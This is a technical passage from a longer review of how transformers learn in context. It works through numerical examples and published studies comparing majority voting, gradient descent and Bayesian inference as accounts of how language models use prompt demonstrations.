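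Now suppose that there are only two possible tasks. In task A, favourable reviews are "foo" and unfavourable ones are "bar". In task B, the labels are the other way round. Under either task, 10% of the labels are wrong. Three of four demonstrations fit A and one fits B:

1. Task A gives the four labels a probability of $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.0729$.
2. Task B gives them a probability of $0.1^3 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$.
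3. If the tasks were equally probable at the start, the posterior odds are 81 to 1 in favour of A.
4. For a favourable query, the probability of "foo" is $\frac{81}{82} \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{82} \times 0.1 = 0.89$.

Each demonstration multiplies the odds by nine or divides them by nine, so only the size of the lead matters:

| Demonstrations for and against | Share of the vote | Unknown coin | Two tasks |
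|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 21 and 19 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.89 |

With two possible tasks, a lead of 21 to 19 is as convincing as a lead of 3 to 1, although in a vote it would be nearly a tie. The predicted probability can't exceed 0.90, because one label in ten is wrong under either task.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each demonstration moves the log-odds by $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats. This is also a vote, but it is for a task, and the total is not divided by the number of demonstrations.

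The winning task must then be applied to the query, and this can reverse the label. If the prompt contains five favourable reviews labelled "foo" and one unfavourable review labelled "bar", a plain vote labels an unfavourable query "foo", five to one. All six demonstrations fit task A, so Bayes' rule gives "bar" a probability of 0.90. A similarity-weighted vote also gives "bar" if the unfavourable review has more weight than the other five combined. If we remove that review, no vote can return "bar". Bayes' rule still can, with almost the same probability as before, because both tasks included "bar" from the start.

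#### Regression

For numerical labels, let the task be a weight vector $w$ whose entries have independent standard normal priors, and let each label be $w \cdot x_i$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable $w$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The posterior is itself a normal distribution, so its peak is also its average, and the ridge prediction is the full Bayesian prediction. When each input is a single number, that prediction is

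$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)}{\sigma^2 + \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

If the noise is very large, the sum in the denominator hardly matters, and the prediction is close to $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$, which is the one-step vote from the previous section with a learning rate of $1/\sigma^2$. The same holds with more dimensions. On very noisy data, Bayesian inference, one step of gradient descent and a weighted vote therefore all give nearly the same answer. With very little noise, the Bayesian prediction approaches least squares, which transformers trained on noiseless regression also matched closely.

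### Which tasks does the average include?

A Bayesian prediction depends on the list of possible tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, controlled that list by training transformers on regression problems with a fixed number $M$ of weight vectors. They then compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. One is ridge regression, which allows every possible weight vector. The other knows the $M$ training tasks and averages over those alone:

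$$\hat{w} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i}(y_i - w^{(m)} \cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

These weights are a softmax, as in attention, but over remembered tasks instead of demonstrations. A task scores highly if it predicts the demonstrated labels with little error.

The inputs had eight dimensions, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the predictor that knows the list. It was nearly optimal on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed this predictor on new tasks and approached ridge regression.

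The effect of further training changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, seeing more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the predictor that knows the list. Above it, more examples made it more like ridge regression, even though memorising the list would have reduced its training error further. Imperfect memory of the list doesn't seem enough to explain this, because the transformer also did better on new tasks than a predictor with a blurred list, in which each task was replaced by a range of similar ones. This was true even with the best amount of blurring.

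Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. They are right, but "non-Bayesian" in their title is easy to misread, because ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior that covers tasks the transformer never saw. They also point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them, so we can't say whether a language model was trained on enough tasks to pass such a threshold.

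#### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would generalise when memorising gives a lower training error. They call the two predictors "memorizing" and "generalizing" and describe the network's output as a mixture of them:

$$\hat{p} = q\,\hat{p}_{\text{mem}} + (1 - q)\,\hat{p}_{\text{gen}}.$$

They apply Bayes' rule a second time to find $q$, with the training data as the evidence and a prior that favours simple predictors. The log-odds of memorising are

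$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training error is. $K$ is a predictor's complexity, which the researchers estimated by measuring the compressed size of its code and data. A longer list of tasks takes more space, so the penalty for memorising grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the first term and the network generalises. With enough training, the first term can overtake the penalty, and the network then loses its ability to solve new tasks.

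Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs. Across many training runs, the formula explained 97% of the variance in regression predictions and agreed with 92% of classification answers. In a third setting, predicting balls drawn from an urn, the rank correlation was 0.97. It is partly expected that so few constants fit this well, because the researchers supplied both predictors and had already found that most networks resembled one or the other. The formula also did well at predicting when a network would switch between them, which was harder. All of these tests used the kinds of sequence seen in training.

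The urn setting also includes a vote. If there are $m$ colours and $n_j$ of the $n$ draws so far were colour $j$, the generalizing predictor gives that colour a probability of $(n_j + 1)/(n + m)$. This is the coin formula extended to more than two outcomes, so a network that has learned to handle new urns behaves as if it were counting balls.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens when there are many training tasks. In urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. They predict that the time needed to memorise grows faster than the number of tasks, and could become infinite if the two predictors give almost the same answers.

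### Two circuits for two Bayesian predictions

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found a similar switch in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains, and traced the networks' computation. A network can predict the next symbol by identifying the chain and recalling its stored probabilities, or by checking what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. Each method is close to optimal for a different Bayesian prior.

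Networks that used the sequence itself relied on an induction head, whose average over the symbols it copies amounts to a vote among the matches. Networks that had memorised the chains used a different circuit:

1. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols.
2. An attention head in the second layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, producing a task vector.
3. The second layer's feed-forward part combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

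To test the memorising circuit, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next symbol with the first chain's probabilities. They also trained simple decoders on the task vectors, and the results suggest that the vectors encode the posterior over the chains, not the transition statistics themselves.

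Below about 94 chains, the memorising circuit developed before the induction head. Above that number, the induction head came first, but with enough training the network later switched to memorising. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that this switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms faster. It roughly doubled when they slowed the induction head's learning, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading. They attribute the upper threshold mainly to the network's limited capacity to turn task vectors into the right probabilities. Networks can therefore lose the ability to generalise, as Wurgaft and colleagues found, but may keep it indefinitely if there are enough tasks.

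In these networks, voting and Bayesian inference are compatible explanations, because the induction head computes a Bayesian prediction by taking a vote. The memorising circuit represents the probability of each task, which is much closer to what most people would mean by inferring the task. In the pretrained models that Gao and Gao studied, the reader heads work more like the induction head than the memorising circuit.

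Bayes' rule also appears in a theory of how copying heads form during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated which attention patterns are most probable given a set of training data. Their one-layer network had to output the previous token at each position, which is the copying step that an induction head needs from an earlier layer. With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, and ordinary training also showed this jump. With linear attention, the copying pattern developed gradually. The theory applies Bayes' rule to the network's attention patterns, not to tasks in a prompt, so it could be correct even if the trained network never did any Bayesian inference.

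### Do language models update like a Bayesian?

With a pretrained model, we don't know the prior, so we can't compute the correct posterior and compare the model's predictions with it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for a property that every suitable Bayesian predictor must have.

If the observations are independent once we know the task, their order carries no information, and statisticians call them exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem states that, under mild conditions, a predictor that treats sequences of any length as exchangeable is equivalent to Bayesian inference with some prior. It follows that a Bayesian can't learn anything by imagining more data. Each imagined observation may change the forecast, but the average change must be zero, which is called the martingale property.

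The coin formula shows how it works. After three heads in four flips, the probability of heads is 2/3. Imagine one more flip. With probability 2/3 it is heads, and the next forecast is 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is tails, and the next forecast is 4/7. The average is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Falck and colleagues show why this matters in practice with the example of a drug trial in which a language model uses the results of 50 real patients to fill in those of 50 missing ones. If the model's forecast drifts as it fills in the missing results, it is using results it generated as evidence.

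They tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. In the coin experiment, a model saw 50 flips and then generated 25 or 100 more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian over 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models left that range more often over 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated in other versions of the test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with more data than it should have.

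Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their evidence supports this well for exact Bayesian inference. The longer tests are weaker evidence against approximate inference, because small mistakes accumulate as a model generates data. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The researchers mostly used short sequences for this reason.

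Passing the test would not rule out a vote either. Suppose a model's probability of heads is the share of heads so far. After three heads in four flips, its average forecast after one more flip is $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{4}{5} + \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{5} = \frac{3}{4}$, the same as its current forecast, so the vote also has the martingale property. The property still holds if each flip's weight is a fixed fraction of the next flip's, even though the forecast then depends on the order of the flips. This simple kind of recency bias therefore could not cause the drift that Falck and colleagues found.

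#### Coins with a changing bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian account. They first asked several models, mostly with two to nine billion parameters, to complete sentences about a single coin flip, and every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little, and models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias was stated. Example flips helped more. Three clearly improved the predictions, although even 100 did not remove the error completely.

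The researchers then changed the coin partway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the next 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. Standard Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not fit the models' predictions well, so they added a discount factor $\gamma$. After each flip, the running totals for heads and tails become

$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + \mathbf{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + \mathbf{1}[\text{tails}],$$

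and the probability of heads is $a/(a+b)$. With $\gamma$ slightly below one, this fitted some models almost perfectly. The researchers attribute most of the remaining deviations to poor priors and not to faulty updating.

But the discounted formula is also a recency-weighted vote. Expanding the totals gives a flip made $k$ steps before the latest one a weight of $\gamma^k$, and the starting values act as extra votes whose weight shrinks over time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a flip ten steps back counts about a third as much as the latest one. The good fit is therefore equally good evidence for a vote. The discount also doesn't show that the models are irrational, since anyone who suspects that a coin might change should give more weight to recent flips. However, Gupta and colleagues report that the amount of attention a model gave to the examples had very little influence on its updating,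 which counts against a vote by attention.

A newer test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), found larger errors. It showed seven instruction-trained models (3 to 70 billion parameters) 100 flips of a coin, one at a time in a conversation, and compared their predictions with the coin formula given earlier. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but they often stayed too close to 50% in smaller models and often went too far towards 0% or 100% in larger ones.

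Overshooting can be consistent with Bayes' rule. In the example with two tasks, three demonstrations out of four justified a probability of 0.89 because the prior allowed no task in between. This explanation is less plausible after 100 flips, because to stay near 100% after seeing about 25 tails, a Bayesian would need a prior that almost rules out moderately biased coins. Instruction training may be part of the problem. Falck and colleagues suggest it as a reason GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coins.

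### Matching a Bayesian and computing a posterior

Samanta and colleagues note that a model's probability of heads on the next coin flip gives only the mean of its posterior, not the shape. After three heads in four flips, a model might predict 0.67 because it started with a uniform prior, or because its prior put all its weight on a 2/3 chance of heads. If the next ten flips are all heads, the prediction rises to 14/16, or 0.88, under the uniform prior but stays at 0.67 under the other.

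Even if a model's predictions all matched those of Bayes' rule, that would not show how the model computes them. A network can compute $(n_+ + 1)/(n + 2)$ by counting the labels and dividing, without representing how probable each bias of the coin is. De Finetti's theorem likewise concerns only a predictor's outputs. Gupta and colleagues ask whether the predictions look Bayesian and do not claim that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

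To show that a model computes a posterior, researchers need to find the probabilities of the tasks in its activations, change them, and see the answer change accordingly. The Markov-chain study comes close to this in a small network. The nearest equivalent in language models is the finding in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that a prompt's task vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors from the separate demonstrations. Addition is the right operation for Bayes' rule if each vector contains log-probabilities, because

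$$\log P(t \mid D) = \log P(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, t) + \text{constant}.$$

An attention head computes an average, though, and averaging loses the number of demonstrations. Three out of four and thirty out of forty give the same average, but in the earlier example their posterior odds are $9^2$ and $9^{20}$. The model would have to recover the number some other way, perhaps from token positions. We also don't know whether these vectors contain task probabilities at all.

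A model can also identify the task well but make poor use of it. Bayesian prediction requires both steps, and another part of *BayesBench* tested them separately. Models were given up to 50 film ratings by an unknown user, classified the user as one of four types, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Some shortfall in the predictions was inevitable, because the models were given only each type's average ratings while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions. But although larger models were better at identifying the type, their predicted ratings did not reliably improve to match.

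## Which tests separate voting, gradient descent and Bayesian inference?

Voting, gradient descent and Bayesian inference often give the same answer, so a useful test needs a prompt on which their answers differ. Four demonstrations are enough for such a prompt. Three are identical, with input (1, 1) and label +1, and the fourth has input (1, 0) and label −1. The query is (1, 0.25).

| Method | Calculation | Answer |
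|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | Three votes to one | +1 |
| Dot-product vote | 3 × 1.25 − 1 × 1 = 2.75 | +1 |
| One gradient step from zero | 2.75η | +1 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance 0.75 to (1, 1), 0.25 to (1, 0) | −1 |
| Exact least-squares fit | −1 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.5 | −1 |

The exact fit must satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = -1$, so its weights are (−1, 2). The second and third rows have the same score apart from the learning rate η, because one gradient step from zero is a dot-product vote. The query lies closer to (1, 0) but has a larger dot product with (1, 1), the longer vector. Two voting rules can therefore disagree just because they measure similarity differently.

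Several of these methods also have a setting that changes the answer. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent starts at 0.275 after one step, is still slightly positive at step 14 (0.013), and turns negative at step 15 (−0.011) on its way to −0.5. Ridge regression, the Bayesian prediction under a standard normal prior, gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{2.75\,\sigma^2 - 1.5}{\sigma^4 + 7\sigma^2 + 3},$$

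where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. The answer is −1 when the variance is below 6/11, or about 0.55, and +1 when it is above. A similarity-weighted vote can go either way too. If its ballots are $e^{-\beta d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the query, the single close example outweighs the three copies once β exceeds $2\ln 3$, or about 2.2.

So if a model answers −1, we can reject the plain majority vote, the dot-product vote and the single gradient step. We still can't choose between a sharp vote, a longer run of gradient descent and Bayesian regression with little noise. To choose between them, we have to vary the prompt and see how the answer changes.

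### What the accounts predict

The first change is to remove two of the three copies.

| | Four demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | +1 | Tie |
| One gradient step | 2.75η | 0.25η |
| Step at which gradient descent turns negative (η = 0.1) | 15 | 8 |
| Noise variance at which ridge regression changes its answer | 0.55 | 2 |
| Exact least-squares fit | −0.5 | −0.5 |

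The exact fit stays the same because three copies impose the same equation as one. This holds only if some rule fits every demonstration perfectly. If the labels conflict, copies affect the least-squares fit too. For a Bayesian who expects noise, each copy is further evidence about the label at (1, 1). With a noise variance of 1, removing two of the three copies changes the prediction from 0.11 to −0.05.

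The next table lists the predictions for five changes to a prompt with numerical labels. Its similarity-weighted vote uses positive weights that sum to one, as in softmax attention.

| Account | Duplicate one demonstration | Add new examples, same label shares | Reorder | Query that calls for a label beyond those shown | Change another example's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority or average | Counts again in full | Same answer | No change | Stays within the range | No effect |
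| Similarity-weighted vote | Counts again in full | Steadier, but distant examples still blur it | No change | Stays within the range | Remaining weights all grow or shrink by the same factor |
| Nearest neighbour | No change | Improves as closer examples appear | No change | Stays within the range | No effect unless the nearest example changes |
| One gradient step | Counts again in full | Improves slowly | No change | Can leave the range | No effect |
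| Gradient descent to an exact fit | No change | Improves until the examples determine the rule | No change | Can leave the range | Relative weights change |
| Bayesian regression with noise | Counts again, but less each time | Improves and becomes more certain | No change | Can leave the range | Relative weights change |

These tests can't separate every pair of accounts. The dot-product vote and the single gradient step agree in every column, and so do the exact fit and Bayesian regression without noise. Ridge regression and gradient descent that stops early are also hard to tell apart, since both begin near the vote and end near the exact fit. Bayesian inference, however, provides a measure of uncertainty, which gradient descent alone does not.

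The reordering column has the same entry for every account because each one, in its simplest form, implies that the order of the examples has no effect. If order does matter, all of these simple versions are wrong, and the result doesn't favour any of them.

### Reordering the examples

The order of the examples does affect accuracy. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on all 24 orders of four example film reviews, two favourable and two unfavourable. The same model could score above 85% with one order and close to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, with another.

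A simple preference for the last label does not explain the effect of order well. Two positive and two negative labels can be arranged in six ways, and the arrangements that worked for one model did not reliably work for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation of the 24 orders' scores was only 0.05. A vote with a recency term would need a different term for each model. That is conceivable, since the balance between Gao and Gao's reader and brake heads varied.

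Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Contextual calibration raised accuracy considerably, but results still varied a good deal between orders.

The effect is smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared reordering the examples with replacing them. For each task, they took ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 points across sets.

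Reordering the examples would not affect accuracy under any rule that ignores order, but it had nearly as large an effect as changing the examples. For GPT-5-nano, reordering had the larger effect, at 2.34 points against 1.98. On tasks with free-form answers, such as school mathematics, the choice of examples mattered 46% more than their order, compared with 9% more in classification. Two points is ten questions out of 500. But accuracy understates the effect of reordering, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong.

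Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. This is evidence against the kind of discounted vote that fitted some models' coin predictions. In such a vote the last few examples always dominate, so shuffling should matter about as much with 1,000 examples as with ten. Lu and colleagues had found no such decline in the effect of shuffling, but their GPT-2 models could read only 1,024 tokens.

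Bertsch and colleagues found that sorting the demonstrations by label did more harm as the prompt grew. On Clinic-150, a set of user requests in 151 categories, sorting 1,169 demonstrations lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token context by 25.7 points. They suggest that the model needs to read each example near examples with other labels. Recency bias could also contribute, because a sorted prompt ends with a run of one label.

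#### Can gradient descent explain the order?

Gradient descent that updates after every example depends on order. Take the four demonstrations again, start from zero, and make one pass with a learning rate of 0.5:

1. If the three copies of (1, 1) come first, the first copy moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which already fits the other two. The negative example then moves them to (−0.25, 0.5), and the query gets −0.125.
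2. If the negative example comes first, the weights move to (−0.5, 0). The first copy of (1, 1) then moves them to (0.25, 0.75), where the other copies leave them, and the query gets 0.4375.

In both cases the answer is the label of the last demonstration. A recency-weighted vote could give the same two answers, and so could Bayesian inference that allows for the rule having changed partway through. A recency effect alone therefore can't distinguish voting, gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

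Two studies from 2026 compared models with a reference that ignores the order of the examples. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models points from an unknown curve, one at a time, and asked them to predict other points on it. The reference was a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that averages over smooth curves. The order of the points affected the language models' final state but not the Gaussian process's.

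Lei and Cooper also found that the models' confidence fell at first and recovered later, while the Gaussian process generally became more certain with more points. That difference is weaker evidence against Bayesian inference, because the Gaussian process is only one form of it. When its settings are fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the points are but not on their values. A Bayesian model that considers several types of curve can become less certain when a new point doesn't fit the type that had seemed most probable.

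The other study, *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), used a game with no labelled examples. Fifty copies of GPT-5 decided whether to join a shared project at each of six prices. In theory, the best decision depends on the current price and not on earlier ones. With three rounds of history and weak dependence between players, the number who joined was off by 0.84 on average when prices rose steadily and by 7.31 when the same prices jumped back and forth in narrowing swings. The researchers conclude that the models extrapolate trends. However, the errors also differed when the models saw no history (6.18 and 15.91), so something other than the remembered order must account for part of the gap.

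### Repeating the examples

In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) lengthened prompts by either adding new demonstrations or repeating existing ones. Accuracy rose with new demonstrations but stayed largely unchanged with repeated ones.

Whether this result favors the exact fit over voting depends on which examples were repeated. If every example is repeated equally often, a vote with weights that sum to one doesn't change either. In our example, the split is 3 to 1 before doubling and 6 to 2 after, which is the same ratio. Doubling the examples also doubles the score from one gradient step, but the answer stays the same.

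Under Bayesian regression, doubling the whole prompt has the same effect on the ridge prediction as halving the noise variance, which can change the answer. With a variance of 1, the prediction falls from 0.11 to −0.02, so the answer changes from +1 to −1. Gradient descent that stops after ten steps of size 0.1 also switches, from 0.12 to −0.12, because doubling the data doubles the size of each step. A model that kept its answer after the doubling would therefore be evidence against both accounts, at least with those settings.

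In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues instead had the model infer rules such as "give the next letter of the alphabet", so the answer didn't have to be among the demonstrated labels. The result shows that repetition adds little once the model has recognised the rule, but not how the model would weigh competing labels.

Repetition did help in one case from *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), a set of tests for models that take images. When Qwen-VL-Chat had to learn names for picture categories from one example each, repeating the examples improved its answers. Repetition did not help consistently on other tasks. Repeating every example equally would not improve a normalised vote or an exact fit. The paper suggests that repetition strengthens the link between picture and name. Another possible explanation is the gate for repeated labels that Gao and Gao found in Qwen's text models.

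Repeating the demonstrations in a prompt may improve predictions because the model processes the examples with more context, not because it counts them twice. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first demonstration normally gets no information from the second. When the demonstrations are repeated, the second copy of the first one can draw on the entire original set. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) repeats demonstrations for this purpose.

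Copying one demonstration while leaving the others alone would separate the accounts in the four-demonstration example, but neither repetition experiment did this. The nearest result is from the earlier test with copies of the query, where four copies determined the answer and one did not. A cleaner test would add copies of an ordinary demonstration and, as a control, the same number of new examples with the same label and about the same similarity to the query. Both additions should move the margin about equally under a vote, while only the new examples should move it under an exact fit.

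### Adding more examples

A plain majority vote does not become more accurate with a longer prompt if the label shares stay the same. Bertsch and colleagues found that going from 10 to 1,000 random demonstrations raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context by an average of 36.8 points over five classification datasets, and by up to 50.8. The model reached 89.3% on Clinic-150, where a plain vote over random examples would be right less than 1% of the time if the 151 categories were equally common. Bertsch and colleagues also cite work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found gains from many demonstrations with Google's Gemini 1.5 in both classification and text generation.

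The other accounts all predict some improvement with more examples, which provide closer neighbours, constrain a fitted rule, or sharpen a posterior. To separate them, we would need to compare the shape of the learning curve with each account's prediction, or intervene on the model.

Bertsch and colleagues intervened on the attention between examples. They suspected that the model looks up relevant examples in its prompt rather than working out a boundary between the categories from all the examples together. If so, exchanging information between the examples should matter little. To test this, they divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything.

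On Banking-77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, the model reached 95% of its normal performance with blocks of 50 examples. Once blocks held about ten examples or more, adding blocks greatly raised accuracy, even though distant examples could not attend to one another. This fits a vote well but is hard to reconcile with von Oswald's version of gradient descent, in which every layer compares the examples with each other to compute residuals.

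The experiment doesn't exclude all forms of gradient descent. A network could keep the temporary model's weights at the query's position and update them by attending to each demonstration in turn, without any exchange between demonstrations. The result is also hard to explain as a simple vote. Each label in such a vote needs information only from its own example, yet performance was near zero with blocks of fewer than ten examples. Perhaps the models need nearby examples to interpret each one, or perhaps very small blocks disrupt a model that wasn't trained with such restrictions.

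The benefit of retrieval also shrank as prompts got longer. On Banking-77, choosing examples that shared words with the query added 51.5 points with one example and 4.9 points with 1,500. A prompt of 1,500 random examples contains about 19 from each category, so the model can find suitable ones without retrieval. But the benefit would also shrink if the model had fitted a good rule, because it would no longer need examples similar to the query.

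For problems that require reasoning, similarity seems to be a poor guide to which examples help. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) studies long prompts whose examples include worked solutions. It cites evidence that a small subset of influential examples often produces most of the gain, and argues that examples should be ordered so that learning progresses smoothly. A vote weighted sharply by similarity could also depend on a few examples, but these should be the ones most similar to the query.

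### Predicting numbers outside the examples' range

With numerical labels, a similarity-weighted vote is an average, so it can't exceed the largest label. The same four demonstrations have labels of −1 and +1, which limits the vote to at most 1 for any query. For the query (1, 3), the exact fit gives 5, ridge regression with a noise variance of 1 gives 2.36, and one gradient step of size 0.1 gives 1.1.

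In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) tested twelve language models on numerical prediction without training them for it. In the linear tasks, each prompt contained 50 examples, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times with new data. They compared the models with simple rules (predict the average label, the last label or a random label) and with standard statistical methods.

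Every language model beat the simple rules on the linear tasks. These were the average errors on one task, in which only one of three inputs affected the answer:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts an average of labels it has seen, so it has the same limit as a vote. Claude's error was 38 times smaller than the forest's. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B, also beat k-nearest-neighbour prediction on all four linear tasks.

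Vacareanu and colleagues don't report separately on queries whose correct label fell outside the range shown, but we can estimate their effect from how the data were generated. When a single input determines the answer, a new case has a 2 in 51 chance of lying beyond all 50 examples. The inputs followed a standard normal distribution and the slope was between 0 and 100, so these cases alone would give any rule confined to the range of the labels an average error of roughly 0.8. Claude's overall average error was 0.14. Unless the 100 runs contained very few such cases, Claude must have predicted values outside the range of the labels in its prompt.

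This is the best evidence here that a pretrained model can do something an averaging vote can't, but it doesn't show which method Claude used. One gradient step can also predict outside the range, though its errors would have been much larger, as they were in the regression studies. Least squares and Bayesian regression make almost the same predictions on data with so little noise. Claude may also have recognised from training that the numbers lay on a line and worked out the slope.

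The models did worse on functions that are harder to recognise. They did poorly when a randomly initialised neural network generated the labels, although they generally still beat the simple rules. Claude 3 Opus did better than k-nearest-neighbour prediction on all five nonlinear formulas in the main comparison, including two that the researchers had invented for it.

Lei and Cooper's experiments suggest how much prior expectations contribute to a model's predictions. Given the same data points, a model predicted better when told the correct type of curve and worse when told the wrong type. Some models also predicted orderly trends without seeing any data, even for inputs in the thousands. A Bayesian account includes such expectations directly in the prior, but gradient descent could also accommodate them by starting from a point other than zero.

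A direct test would have the model predict values at increasing distances beyond the examples. A vote should level off near the most extreme labels, a fitted line should keep rising, and a standard Gaussian process should drift back towards its prior mean. None of these studies reports that comparison for a pretrained model given labelled examples.

### Does one example change the influence of another?

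We can measure a demonstration's influence by changing its label slightly and seeing how far the prediction moves. In our example, the exact fit at the query is 0.25 times the average label at (1, 1) plus 0.75 times the label at (1, 0). The three copies at (1, 1) share the 0.25, so each has an influence of 0.083. If we remove two of them, the remaining copy has an influence of 0.25. Under one gradient step, that copy's influence is 1.25η whether or not the other two are present.

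A softmax vote complicates the comparison, because the division that Dragutinović and colleagues treat as an adaptive learning rate makes every weight depend on every example. Removing an example from a vote raises the influence of all the others, but by the same factor. The useful quantity is therefore the ratio of two influences:

| Method | One copy of (1, 1) relative to (1, 0), three copies | The same ratio, one copy |
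|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 1 | 1 |
| Dot-product vote or one gradient step | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Exact fit | 0.11 | 0.33 |

If adding a third example changes the ratio between the weights of two others, the model isn't taking a vote weighted by fixed similarities. Gradient descent with more than one step would change this ratio, and so would Bayesian regression.

Another test, which changes labels instead of inputs, can distinguish a plain vote from Bayesian inference over a few possible tasks. In the earlier example with two opposite tasks and 10% wrong labels, suppose all four demonstrations favour the same task. Reversing one of them lowers the predicted probability of that task's label from 0.90 to 0.89, and reversing a second lowers it to 0.50. In a plain vote, each reversal would lower that label's share by the same amount, from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5.

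The published experiments are close to these tests but not the same. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of some demonstrations and gave each one the correct answer for its new input. Accuracy could fall substantially on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems, especially for smaller models and when more of the examples were changed. A similarity-weighted vote allows correct demonstrations to do harm, since the new input may be less similar to the query or more similar to queries with a different answer. The experiment measures the total effect on accuracy, so it doesn't show whether one example's influence depends on another.

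Jiang and colleagues found that later examples can suppress the effect of errors in earlier ones, and that late errors do more damage to the model's internal representation of the task. These results could reflect a real interaction between examples, or just a larger weight on recent ones.

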